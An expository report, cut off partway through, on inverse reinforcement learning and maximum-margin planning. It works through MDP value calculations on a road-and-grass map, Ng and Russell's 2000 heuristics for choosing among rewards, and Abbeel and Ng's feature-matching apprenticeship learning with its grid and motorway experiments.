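# Maximum-margin planning and the search for a reward that explains an expert's behaviour

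## Background: tasks, experts and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding, from a record of an expert performing a task, a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is the best available. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an agent plans its actions to maximise the total. IRL reverses ordinary planning, which starts from the reward and produces behaviour. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) proposed a method of this kind for mobile robots navigating open country. The method chooses the reward so that the expert's plan scores higher than every alternative by a clear margin.

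This report covers how a learner should find a reward that explains an expert's behaviour, and whether having that reward is more useful than copying the expert's actions. Many different rewards usually fit the same demonstrations equally well, and how the learner should choose one of them remains unsettled.

### A vehicle on a map

Most work on the inverse problem describes the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a vehicle might have to cross a map of square cells, some road and some grass. Ratliff and colleagues used maps like this in their experiments, with moves from a cell to any of its eight neighbours. The cells are the *states* of the MDP and the moves are its *actions*. The *transition probability* p(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. On dry ground every move might succeed, while on wet grass the vehicle might slide into the wrong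 cell one time in ten. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present cell and the chosen move, not on the vehicle's earlier route. The MDP also has a *reward* R(s,a) for taking action a in state s. People who write path planners usually speak of costs instead, which are negative rewards.

A *policy*, π, is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Unlike a route, it also covers cells that the vehicle reaches only by accident.

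To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that each collects. The usual sum is a *discounted* one, in which a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ times its face value, for some number γ between 0 and 1. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, give two reasons for this. The factor γ sets how much the future matters relative to the present, and with γ below 1 the sum stays finite even if the task never ends. (A trip that always ends can do without it, with γ = 1.) The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum from that state onwards:

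V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s and choosing every action by π.

Suppose the map has only two routes to the goal. One crosses the grass, with three moves onto grass cells and then a move into the goal. The other follows the road, with five moves onto road cells and then a move into the goal. A move onto road has a reward of −1, a move onto grass has a reward of −3, and entering the goal or staying there has a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, the value of the start cell is −3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −8.13 if the vehicle takes the grass route. If it takes the road, the value is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561), or about −4.10, so the road is the better route even though it is longer.

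An *optimal policy* is one whose value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Several policies can be optimal at once, but they all share the same values, V*, and those values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ], summing over the next states s′.

In words, the value of a cell is the reward of the best move plus the discounted value of wherever that move leads. In the example, the first road cell has value −3.44, so setting off along the road is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−3.44), which is −4.10 again. Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, uses the equation to compute V*. It starts from any guess, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess and repeats until the numbers stop changing. On maps where every move succeeds, search algorithms such as Dijkstra's and A* find the best path faster,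 but like value iteration they can't start without the reward.

### Counting visits

The value of a policy has a second form, and most of the mathematics of the inverse problem depends on it. Rather than follow the vehicle through time, one can count how often it takes each action in each cell. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define the *occupancy measure* of a policy as

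ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s | π), summing over all times t.

The occupancy of a state-action pair (s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy visits state s and takes action a there. Ratliff and colleagues call these numbers state-action frequency counts. For the vehicle on the grass route, the three moves onto grass have occupancies 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and every move on the road has occupancy 0. If the driver tosses a fair coin at the start to choose a route, each move has half the occupancy it would have if the driver always took that route.

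The expected reward at time t is the sum, over all states and actions, of P(s_t = s | π) π(a|s) R(s,a). Multiply by γᵗ, add up over time, and collect the terms that belong to the same state and action. The result is

total expected reward = Σ ρ_π(s,a) R(s,a), summing over all states and actions.

So a policy's total reward is the sum of the rewards weighted by how often the policy collects them. ρ captures all of the task's dynamics and the driver's behaviour, and the reward enters only as a multiplier. This separation suits the inverse problem because an observer can estimate how often an expert does things without knowing what the expert is trying to achieve.

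Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure. The vehicle can't leave a cell more often than it arrives there, so the occupancies of all actions in a state must add up to the chance of starting in that state plus the discounted flow into it from elsewhere:

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ p(s|s′,a) ρ(s′,a), with the last sum over all previous states s′ and actions a.

Any non-negative table that meets this condition in every state belongs to exactly one policy, a result that Ho and Ermon take from earlier work by Umar Syed and colleagues. The policy's probability of choosing an action in a state is that action's occupancy divided by the total for the state. Planning therefore becomes a linear programme, a search for the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Ratliff and colleagues build their method on occupancy measures, which are easier to combine than the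 policies themselves.

### Rewards made from features

A map of a million cells with eight moves in each has eight million separate rewards, and no expert will ever drive enough routes to pin them all down. The common remedy is to assume that the reward depends on a few measured properties, called *features*. For open terrain these might be layers of a map that record elevation, slope and vegetation. For motorway driving, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest features such as whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. Write f(s,a) for the list of feature values that go with an action in a state. A *linear reward* multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

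R(s,a) = w·f(s,a) = w₁f₁(s,a) + w₂f₂(s,a) + …

The learner now has to find only the weights w. The two-route example has two features, "this move enters a road cell" and "this move enters a grass cell", with weights −1 and −3.

Putting a linear reward into the definition of value gives E[Σ γᵗ w·f(s_t,a_t)]. The weights are the same at every step and on every route, so they come out of the expectation:

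value = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ f(s_t,a_t)].

The list μ(π) holds the *feature expectations* of the policy, the discounted total of each feature that it can be expected to run up. It is also the occupancy measure with each visit multiplied by the features found there, so μ(π) = Σ ρ_π(s,a) f(s,a). (Notation varies: Ratliff and colleagues write μ for the occupancy measure itself and Fμ for the feature totals.) For the vehicle the totals look like this:

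| Policy | Road total | Grass total | Value with weights −1 and −3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across the grass | 0 | 2.71 | −8.13 |
| Along the road | 4.10 | 0 | −4.10 |
| Coin toss between the two | 2.05 | 1.36 | −6.11 |

An observer can estimate the expert's row of such a table from recordings alone. Abbeel and Ng add up the discounted features along each recorded trip and average the totals. They cut each recording off after a finite number of steps because discounting makes the rest negligible.

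Now suppose that the costs are unknown but an expert takes the road. If the expert is acting optimally, 4.10 times the cost of road can't exceed 2.71 times the cost of grass. With positive costs, grass must therefore cost at least 1.51 times as much as road. We can't infer anything more from the demonstration, which fits a ratio of 2 as well as a ratio of 200. Costs of zero everywhere also fit, because all routes then tie.

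The linear form limits which rewards can be expressed. If a driver avoids the north side of the map because of a locked gate, and no feature records gates, then no choice of weights can express that reason. Two policies with the same feature expectations also get the same value under every w, even if they produce different driving.

### Copying actions or inferring a reward

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of an expert's states and actions. *Behavioural cloning*, one of the two main ways to use demonstrations, treats them as a supervised learning problem and needs neither a reward nor planning. The learner fits a function from states to actions, using each recorded state as an input and the expert's action in that state as the correct output.

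Inverse reinforcement learning arrives at a policy indirectly. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner receives the demonstrations and an MDP without its reward function, and looks for the reward that best explains the demonstrations. A planner then computes a policy for that reward.

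Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between cloning a policy and learning a reward with a robot that learns to drive across a city from an expert's routes. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a certain junction, which is no help at junctions the expert never visited. A learner that looks for the reward might find that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and it can apply that preference to streets the expert never drove. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a related argument about changes in the task. If the ground becomes more slippery, the old policy may be useless. The reward still describes what the driver wants, so the planner can use it to compute a new policy.

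Ho and Ermon ask why a learner that aims to act like the expert should learn a cost function. A cost function doesn't tell the learner how to act, and many algorithms can find one only by repeatedly solving a full planning or reinforcement learning problem. This is a serious objection for a learner that starts from nothing.

Ratliff and colleagues describe how the software of outdoor robots in the 2000s was usually divided into two parts. A perception system turned sensor readings into features of the terrain, and a planning system took a map with a cost for each location and computed the lowest-cost path through it. The planners were fast and worked well over long distances, but roboticists lacked a good way to turn features into costs. Engineers did this by hand, with rules that they "painstakingly validated" by watching what the robot did. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning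 from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, report that on rough ground the cost function has a large impact on how a robot behaves and performs. A learned reward could replace the hand-made costs without any change to the planner.

ALVINN, a behavioural cloning system from the late 1980s, used a neural network to predict a vehicle's steering angle from an image of the road ahead. *Learning to Search*, by Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, calls this approach myopic. A choice that is good for the next second can lead to a dead end a kilometre later, so the features of the present moment would have to capture the distant consequences of each action, which a planner is meant to work out. Small errors in single decisions can also add up to a path that never reaches the goal. The paper describes tuning robot behaviour by hand as "guess-and-check", which is slow and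 expensive even for skilled people.

Abbeel and Ng made a similar complaint, based on their own work with robots and conversations with engineers in industry. They wrote that they could drive but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well, since it would have to state exactly how to weigh following distance against speed, lane changes and distance from pedestrians. In practice, people adjusted these weights until the behaviour looked right.

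Most of this testimony comes from researchers who were proposing an alternative, which is a reason to give it somewhat less weight. But at least one direct comparison supports it. In *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012) tested learned and hand-tuned systems in simulation and on a real vehicle, and found that learning from demonstrations gave better driving and took less of the expert's time.

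### The margin of a classifier

The "margin" in maximum-margin planning comes from a simpler problem, sorting points into two classes. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b for each point x and assigns the class by the sign of the score, which draws a straight line (in higher dimensions, a flat surface) between the classes. If one line separates the training points, many others usually do too, and some run so close to a point that a slightly different new point would land on the wrong side. The margin is the distance from the line to the nearest training point, and a maximum-margin classifier, such as a support vector machine, picks the line with the largest margin. The raw score can't measure this distance, because doubling w and b doubles every score without moving the line. The usual solution is to find the shortest w that gives every training point in one class a score of at least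 1 and every training point in the other a score of at most −1. When the classes overlap, the classifier lets some points fall short and adds a penalty for each shortfall.

Abbeel and Ng noticed that the search for a reward has the same form. The expert's feature expectations are the only member of one class, and the feature expectations of rival policies make up the other. A vector w that separates the two classes defines a reward under which the expert scores higher than the rivals, and the margin measures by how much. The problem with scale also carries over. Doubling the costs from 1 and 3 to 2 and 6 increases the road's advantage over the grass from 4.03 to 8.07, but the vehicle still drives the same route.

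## 2000: the inverse problem and its trivial answers

Control engineers studied a similar inverse problem long before anyone posed it for Markov decision processes (MDPs). In 1964 Rudolf Kalman took a controller as given and asked for which costs it would be optimal. The controllers were linear, meaning that they set a control signal, such as the angle of a rudder, by multiplying each measured quantity by a fixed number and adding the results. Kalman considered only quadratic costs and systems with a single control signal, and he solved that case completely. According to lecture slides from McGill University, Stephen Boyd and colleagues dealt with the general linear-quadratic case in 1994, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first formulation for MDPs in 2000.

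The proposal goes back to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). One motive was scientific. A biologist cannot look up an animal's reward function, so what a foraging bee is trading off has to be inferred from what it does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also credit Russell with warning that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

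### A condition for optimality

Ng and Russell started with the easiest case for the observer, who knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ and the expert's action in every state, even those the expert would hardly ever reach. To keep the algebra short, they made rewards depend only on the state. With N states, the reward R is a column of N numbers, and so is V, the value of each state under the expert's policy. The N-by-N matrices P_π and P_a describe the dynamics. Row i of P_π lists the probabilities of landing in each state after the expert's action in state i, and row i of P_a lists the same probabilities after action a. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

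The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so

V = R + γP_πV, which rearranges to V = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R.

The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. It equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, and its entry in row i and column j is the expert's occupancy of state j on trips that start in state i.

Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the rest from the Bellman equation. In state s, the expert's action is worth R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Any other action is also worth R(s) plus γ times the expected value of wherever it leads. R(s) and γ appear on both sides and drop out, which leaves P_πV ≥ P_aV in every row. Putting in the formula for V gives the condition:

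(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The expert's policy is optimal exactly when R meets this condition. If no single change of action improves on V in any state, V already solves the Bellman optimality equation, so policies that differ from the expert's in many states at once cannot do better either. Checking the condition takes much less work than comparing the expert's policy with every other policy. A grid of 25 cells with four moves has 4²⁵ policies, about 10¹⁵, but the condition consists of only 75 inequalities, three for each cell.

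For example, suppose a task has two states, road and grass, and a vehicle can move to either at every step. The expert always chooses the road. Since the expert will be on the road from the next step onwards, being on road now instead of grass is worth R_road − R_grass. From the condition, we learn only that this difference is not negative.

### Rewards that explain nothing

Just as costs of zero fitted the choice between road and grass, R = 0 meets the condition whatever the expert does. So does any constant reward. If the reward is c in every state, each state has value c/(1 − γ). Each row of P_π and of P_a sums to 1, so P_πV and P_aV are equal and their difference is zero. Every policy is optimal, including the expert's, because the agent receives the same reward whatever it does.

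Requiring the expert's policy to be the *only* optimal one doesn't help much, as Vaidyanath explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of the 2000 paper. It rules out R = 0 but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. In the two-state task, a reward of 0.000001 for road and 0 for grass meets this requirement, as do countless larger rewards, and the requirement gives no grounds for choosing among them. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in all three of their algorithms. They added "natural heuristics" to get a single answer.

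### Choosing by the largest gap

Their main heuristic favours rewards under which the expert's action is much better than the next best one. In state i, the gap between the expert's action and action a is row i of (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R. Write this as gap(i,a). The program is then:

maximise Σ_i [ min over a of gap(i,a) ] − λ Σ_i |R_i|

subject to gap(i,a) ≥ 0 for every state i and action a, and −R_max ≤ R_i ≤ R_max,

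where a runs over the actions that the expert does not choose. The minimum picks out the strongest alternative in each state. The second sum is an L1 penalty, the total of the absolute rewards multiplied by a number λ that the user sets. Although the minimum and the absolute values aren't linear, a standard trick makes the whole thing a linear program. One introduces a new variable for each state, requires it to be no larger than any of that state's gaps, and maximises the sum of the new variables. The absolute values yield to a similar substitution.

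The bound R_max deals with a problem of scale that classifiers also have. Without it, and with a small enough λ, the program could improve its score forever by multiplying the reward, so it would have no solution. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that the bound affects only the scale of the answer, not which states receive a reward, so the user can set it to any positive number.

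The L1 penalty favours small rewards in few states, which Ng and Russell regarded as simpler, and it tends to set many entries to exactly zero. Roughly, a state keeps its reward only if each unit of that reward widens the gaps by more than λ. Scaling R up increases the gaps and the penalty by the same factor. If some reward has gaps that outweigh its penalty, the program therefore scales it up until it hits the bound. Otherwise, the answer is R = 0. In the two-state task, the gaps add up to 2(R_road − R_grass), so the program returns R_max for road and −R_max for grass for any λ below 2, and zero for both for any λ above 2.

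Ng and Russell proposed setting λ just below this critical value, which gives the simplest reward that still explains some of the expert's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues derived a formula for the critical value, but in practice they recommend finding it by bisection, solving the program repeatedly and halving the interval containing the value each time.

The optimality condition is also a strong assumption about the expert. If the demonstrator pursues one goal and then another, there may be no single informative reward that makes all the recorded actions optimal, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the program is then likely to return R = 0. They had animal experiments in mind, where a subject often works through a series of subgoals. Their example is a snake on a 48 × 48 grid that pursues a reward, which jumps to a random cell each time the snake collects it. They cut the recording at each jump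 and solve a separate program for each piece, requiring optimality only in the states the snake visited during that piece. This works if the cut points are known, as they assumed in the example.

### Features and recorded trips

A table with one reward per state cannot be used when the state is a continuous position and speed, so Ng and Russell wrote the reward for such tasks as a weighted sum of fixed features. A policy's value is then also linear in these weights, so a linear program can still find the weights.

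There are infinitely many states in which to check the expert's action, so the algorithm now checks only a large random sample of them. The features may also be too crude for any weights to make the expert optimal everywhere, so the algorithm no longer forbids negative gaps but counts them double. A gap of x adds x to the total if it is positive and 2x if it is negative.

The last of the three algorithms works from recordings. The observer doesn't need the transition probabilities or the expert's full policy, but must be able to simulate trips under any policy and to compute the best policy for any reward. All trips start in the same state. (If they don't, one can add an artificial first state that leads to the real ones at random.) The algorithm estimates the expert's feature expectations from the recorded trips. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject from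 2018, describes the loop that follows:

1. Begin a list of rival policies with one random policy, and estimate its feature totals by simulation.
2. Choose the weights, each between −1 and 1, to maximise the sum of the expert's leads over the rivals on the list, counting negative leads double.
3. Compute the best policy for the new reward and add it to the list.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a large number of rounds.

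This algorithm compares whole policies from the start onwards, and only those on its list, rather than single actions in every state. The example of the vehicle with two routes shows how much the result depends on that list. The expert again takes the road (road total 4.10). Suppose the first rival is the grass route (grass total 2.71), and the vehicle can also drive up and down the road for ever, for a road total of 10.

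| Round | Rivals on the list | Road weight | Grass weight | Best plan under these weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Grass route | 1 | −1 | Drive on the road for ever |
| 2 | Grass route, endless road driving | −0.66 | −1 | Road route and grass route tie |
| 3 | The same, with the grass route listed twice | 0 | −1 | Anything that stays on the road |

In the second round, the program reduces the expert's lead over the grass route to zero. Lowering the road weight by one unit shrinks that lead by 4.10 but adds 5.90 to the expert's lead over endless driving, a plan no driver would consider. The third round happens only if the planner breaks the tie in favour of the grass. The true costs of 1 and 3 correspond to weights of −0.33 and −1, which the loop never finds.

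### Three test problems

Ng and Russell tried each algorithm on a small problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a later reimplementation by Shaz-5, documents the set-ups. The tabular algorithm's problem was a 5 × 5 grid on which an agent travels from the lower-left corner to the upper-right one, where the task ends. The agent moves in the four compass directions, with a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction instead, and only the goal cell has a reward. Given the complete optimal policy, the program recovered a reward close to the true one. Without the L1 penalty, the recovered reward was uneven and dipped well below zero in places; adding the penalty made it nearly flat apart from the goal.

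The second problem was the mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 per step until the car arrives, without discounting. The learner built its reward from 26 bell-shaped features spread over the car's position. The learned reward stayed between about −2.5067 and −2.5063 over the whole range, so it was effectively constant and correct up to scale. A constant reward isn't trivial here because the task ends at the top, so a penalty on each step makes it optimal to arrive as quickly as possible, while a bonus would make it optimal never to arrive. In a variant that rewarded the car for being near the bottom of the hill, the learned reward was high in the right region but had a spurious bump or dip towards the right-hand end.

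Ng and Russell tested the algorithm that learns from recordings on a continuous version of the grid, a square with sides of length 1. Each action moved the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus noise, and the true reward was 1 inside a small square in one corner and 0 elsewhere. After about 15 rounds, the policy computed from the learned reward differed from the optimal policy in 3 to 10 per cent of the state space. However, they could usually detect no difference in value between the two policies under the true reward.

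Zhu and colleagues repeated the tabular test on a larger scale, with a 16 × 16 grid, five actions (including staying put) and a 10 per cent chance of a random move. Solving the program took 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between the learned and the true reward, which is 1 for proportional rewards and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.85. The optimal policy for the learned reward matched the expert's action in 94 per cent of states. The program requires the expert's action to be optimal in every state, so in the other 6 per cent another action is presumably equally good under the learned reward.

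### Whether the largest gap is the expert's own

These results show that the heuristic can recover useful rewards in small problems, but they are weaker evidence that it finds the true reward. In the 5 × 5 grid, only one cell has a nonzero true reward, and an L1 penalty favours rewards of that kind. Off-road terrain, where every cell has a negative reward, would be a harder test.

The usual argument for a large gap is that, as The Gradient puts it, a reward ought to distinguish clearly between desired and undesired policies. This helps in practice because errors in the estimated transition probabilities and approximations in the planner are unlikely to change the chosen action if its value is much higher than that of any other action. This robustness is a reason to expect the learner to reproduce the expert's behaviour on the same task, but it has no bearing on what the expert wanted.

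If the expert is optimal, the demonstrations contain no evidence about the size of the gap, since an optimal driver takes the better route however small its advantage. If the true rewards in the two-state task are −1 for road and −3 for grass, and R_max is 3, the program returns +3 and −3 for any λ below 2. The vehicle still drives on the road, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the error. The error matters on a map with a goal, where entering the goal and staying there both give a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, driving up and down the road for ever has a discounted return of 30, so the vehicle never goes to the goal. Ng and Russell recommended learning rewards because a reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", but a reward that the heuristic selects may fail to transfer.

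If experts made more mistakes when two options were close in value, consistent choices would suggest large gaps between the options. Later probabilistic methods make an assumption of this kind. Ramachandran and Amir replaced the earlier heuristics with a probability distribution over rewards, based on prior knowledge and the expert's actions, and reported "strong improvement" over heuristic methods.

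Operations researchers faced the same choice in their field, inverse optimisation, and mostly chose differently. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reports that the most common rule is to start from an earlier estimate of the objective and change it only as much as the observed decisions require. This rule is easier to defend because the preference for one answer comes from a stated belief about the objective, but Ng and Russell wanted a method that did not need such a belief.

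For some experts, no rule for choosing among rewards would be enough. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers experts who maximise a reward while keeping another total, such as the expected number of risky manoeuvres, below a limit. The best policy under a limit may have to choose actions at random, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. The paper proves that in some tasks, every reward that IRL could infer has optimal policies that break the limit.

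Ng and Russell left imperfect experts to future work. Vaidyanath reports that they suggested methods that allow for noise in the expert's observations and actions, and rewards that fit the behaviour only in particular regions of the state space when it is far from optimal overall. They also hoped to find rewards from which an agent can learn quickly, which a small L1 penalty does not guarantee.

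## 2004 to 2008: matching the expert's feature totals

Ng and Russell's heuristics picked one reward out of many, with no guarantee that it was the expert's. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng stopped trying to identify the reward and instead sought a policy that performs as well as the expert under the expert's own, unknown reward. If that reward is linear in known features, a learner can do this without finding the weights, by matching the expert's feature expectations. These are the discounted totals of features, such as road and grass, that the expert accumulates.

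### Why equal totals give equal value

Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations and μ(π) the learner's, and suppose that the distance between them is at most ε. The true weights w are unknown, but assume that the length of w is at most 1. Then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)|

≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first line holds because value is linear in the feature totals. The second follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The argument holds for any w within the length limit, so the learner's value is within ε of the expert's whichever w is the true one. The limit on the length of w only fixes the scale.

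This inequality works around the ambiguity of rewards more than it resolves it. Just as many rewards fit the demonstrations as before, but on this task it no longer matters which of them is right. Gammelli and colleagues still teach the inequality in 2026 as the answer to the ambiguity.

### The loop

Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities, or has a simulator, and can compute the best policy for any given reward. Their algorithm runs as follows:

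1. Start a list with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Among all w of length at most 1, find the one that maximises the expert's *smallest* lead over the policies on the list. Call this lead t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Compute the best policy for the reward w·f, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the maximum-margin classifier again, so standard software for support vector machines can solve it. It maximises the smallest lead, so a large lead over one rival cannot make up for a deficit against another. That was possible in Ng and Russell's loop for recorded trips, which maximised the sum of the leads.

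The example of the vehicle with two routes shows the difference. The totals are still 4.10 for the expert's road route, 2.71 for the grass route and 10 for driving on the road forever.

| Round | Policies on the list | Road weight | Grass weight | Margin t | Best plan under these weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Grass route | 0.83 | −0.55 | 4.91 | Drive on the road for ever |
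| 2 | Grass route, endless road driving | −0.26 | −0.97 | 1.54 | Road route |
| 3 | The same, plus the road route | – | – | 0 | Stop |

In this example, the older loop never settles on the road route, while the new one finds it in the second round. The new loop's weights are still wrong, because they penalize grass 3.69 times as heavily as road when the true ratio is 3. That figure is 10 divided by 2.71, the totals of the two rejected policies, and it would be the same if the true ratio were 2 or 200.

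When the loop stops, for every w of length at most 1, at least one policy on the list has a value within ε of the expert's. Which policy that is depends on the unknown w, so either a person looks through the policies and picks a good one, or the learner mixes them. To mix them, the learner chooses a policy at random with set probabilities at the start of each trip and follows it to the end. Its expected totals are then a weighted average of the totals on the list. The margin t equals the distance from μ_E to the nearest such average, so the best mixture comes within ε of the expert's totals and the inequality above applies to it. With k features, a mixture of k + 1 policies is always enough.

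The output is therefore usually a mixture that matches the expert only on average. An expert who drives half of every trip on grass can have the same totals as a mixture that drives entirely on the road one day and entirely on grass the next.

### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng also gave a version that needs no classifier. It keeps a single point m, the totals of the current mixture, and begins with m at the totals of the first policy. Each round sets w = μ_E − m, computes the best policy for that w, and draws the line from m to the new policy's totals μ_new. It then moves m to the point on this line nearest to μ_E:

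m ← m + α(μ_new − m), with α = (μ_new − m)·(μ_E − m) / ‖μ_new − m‖².

The new policy is optimal for w, so it scores at least as much under w as the expert does. Its totals therefore lie level with the expert's or beyond them in the direction of w, and the line towards them must pass closer to μ_E than m does. As long as the distance exceeds ε, every round multiplies it by at most √k / √(k + (1−γ)²ε²). Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so the distance can't start above √k/(1−γ). Both versions of the algorithm consequently stop after at most

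O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) showed that the projection method is a special case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm of 1956. The totals that mixtures of policies can reach form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are totals of deterministic policies, and there can be too many to list, up to the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Frank–Wolfe finds the point of such a set closest to a target by repeatedly maximising a linear function over the set, which here means solving an ordinary planning problem. Known results about the algorithm remove the logarithm from the projection method's bound. Zahavy and colleagues also added "away steps", which take weight off policies that entered the mixture early and no longer help. The error then shrinks by a constant factor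 per round, so the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε). This version was clearly faster on a 5 × 5 grid and in a driving simulator.

### How many demonstrations

So far μ_E has been exact. In practice the learner averages over m recorded trips, and Abbeel and Ng prove that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

recordings are enough to bring the learner within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expectation, to each feature separately and then adds up the k chances of failure. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, so a larger map with the same features needs no more demonstrations.

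The bound is very conservative. With 64 features, a tolerated loss of 5 per cent of the largest possible value, and 95 per cent confidence, it requires about 400,000 recordings. If the true reward is not quite linear in the features, the learner's loss increases in proportion to the linear approximation's largest error in any state.

### A grid and a motorway

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on 128 × 128 grids in which 30 per cent of moves went in a random direction. They divided each grid into 64 square regions with one feature per region, and gave each region a positive reward with probability 0.1 and none otherwise. The two versions converged at similar speeds over 30 rounds, though the projection method was slightly faster.

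They then varied the number of recorded trips and compared the learner with three simple imitators. One repeated the expert's action in any state it had seen and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region. One of them always took the expert's most frequent action there, and the other chose actions in the same proportions as the expert. The reward-based learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few trips, far fewer than the imitators needed, and the two with regional rules never reached that level. It needed even fewer trips when told in advance which regions had rewards. The comparison somewhat favoured the reward-based learner, because it also had the exact transition probabilities and a perfect planner, which the imitators lacked.

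The second experiment used a simulated motorway. The car drove at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and could use three lanes or the verge on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. One researcher demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. After 30 rounds, the researchers picked a policy from the list by inspection.

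| Style | Collisions: expert, learner | Right lane: expert, learner | Learned weight on collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.598, 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117, 0.133 | 0.470, 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.706, 0.745 | −0.106 |
| Right verge, returning to the road to hit cars | 0.060, 0.057 | 0.291, 0.267 | 0.108 |
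| Middle lane, ignoring all other cars | 0.060, 0.054 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.009 |

The learner reproduced every style, including the dangerous ones. It matched collisions most closely and lanes less closely. The nasty driver spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, while the learner spent 32 per cent. Nobody had written down a true reward for any style, so the experiment could not measure how much value the learner lost through these differences.

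### What the weights stand for

The learned weights mostly make sense. Collisions have a negative weight for the nice driver and a positive one for the nasty driver. But Abbeel and Ng stress that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, and the fifth style shows why. That driver never left the middle lane, so the demonstration gives no reason to prefer one side of the road to the other, yet the learned weight is −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right.

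In the projection method, w is the difference between the expert's feature totals and the learner's, so it measures the learner's remaining error and shrinks to zero as the learner succeeds. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, call such a w a "witness" to the gap between learner and expert. Their method trains a neural network to close the gap directly, using features learned during training. Given a single demonstration without recorded actions, it scored 16 per cent higher on average than competing methods on simulated control tasks.

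The 2004 algorithm is therefore a poor way to recover the reward itself. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, ran it on a 16 × 16 grid with one feature per cell, so that w was the complete reward function. Even rows were better than odd rows, but the optimal policy did not show this. The recovered reward missed the pattern. It also varied widely between runs, because each run began with a different random policy. Their own method recovered the preference for even rows, but it was also given demonstrations by worse drivers, ranked by quality.

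### A game against the reward

Because the inequality is two-sided, matching prevents the learner from doing much worse than the expert but also from doing much better, which is why Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* classes the method as direct imitation. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) removed the upper limit by assuming that the learner knows the *sign* of each weight. Drivers may disagree about how bad a collision is compared with a delay, for example, but most would agree that both are bad.

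If a feature is bad, one can replace it with its negative, so that more of every feature is better. The weights are then all non-negative, and rescaling makes them add up to 1. Syed and Schapire imagine an opponent who picks the weights to make the learner look as poor as possible next to the expert. The learner wants the mixture of policies that achieves

v* = max over mixtures ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ].

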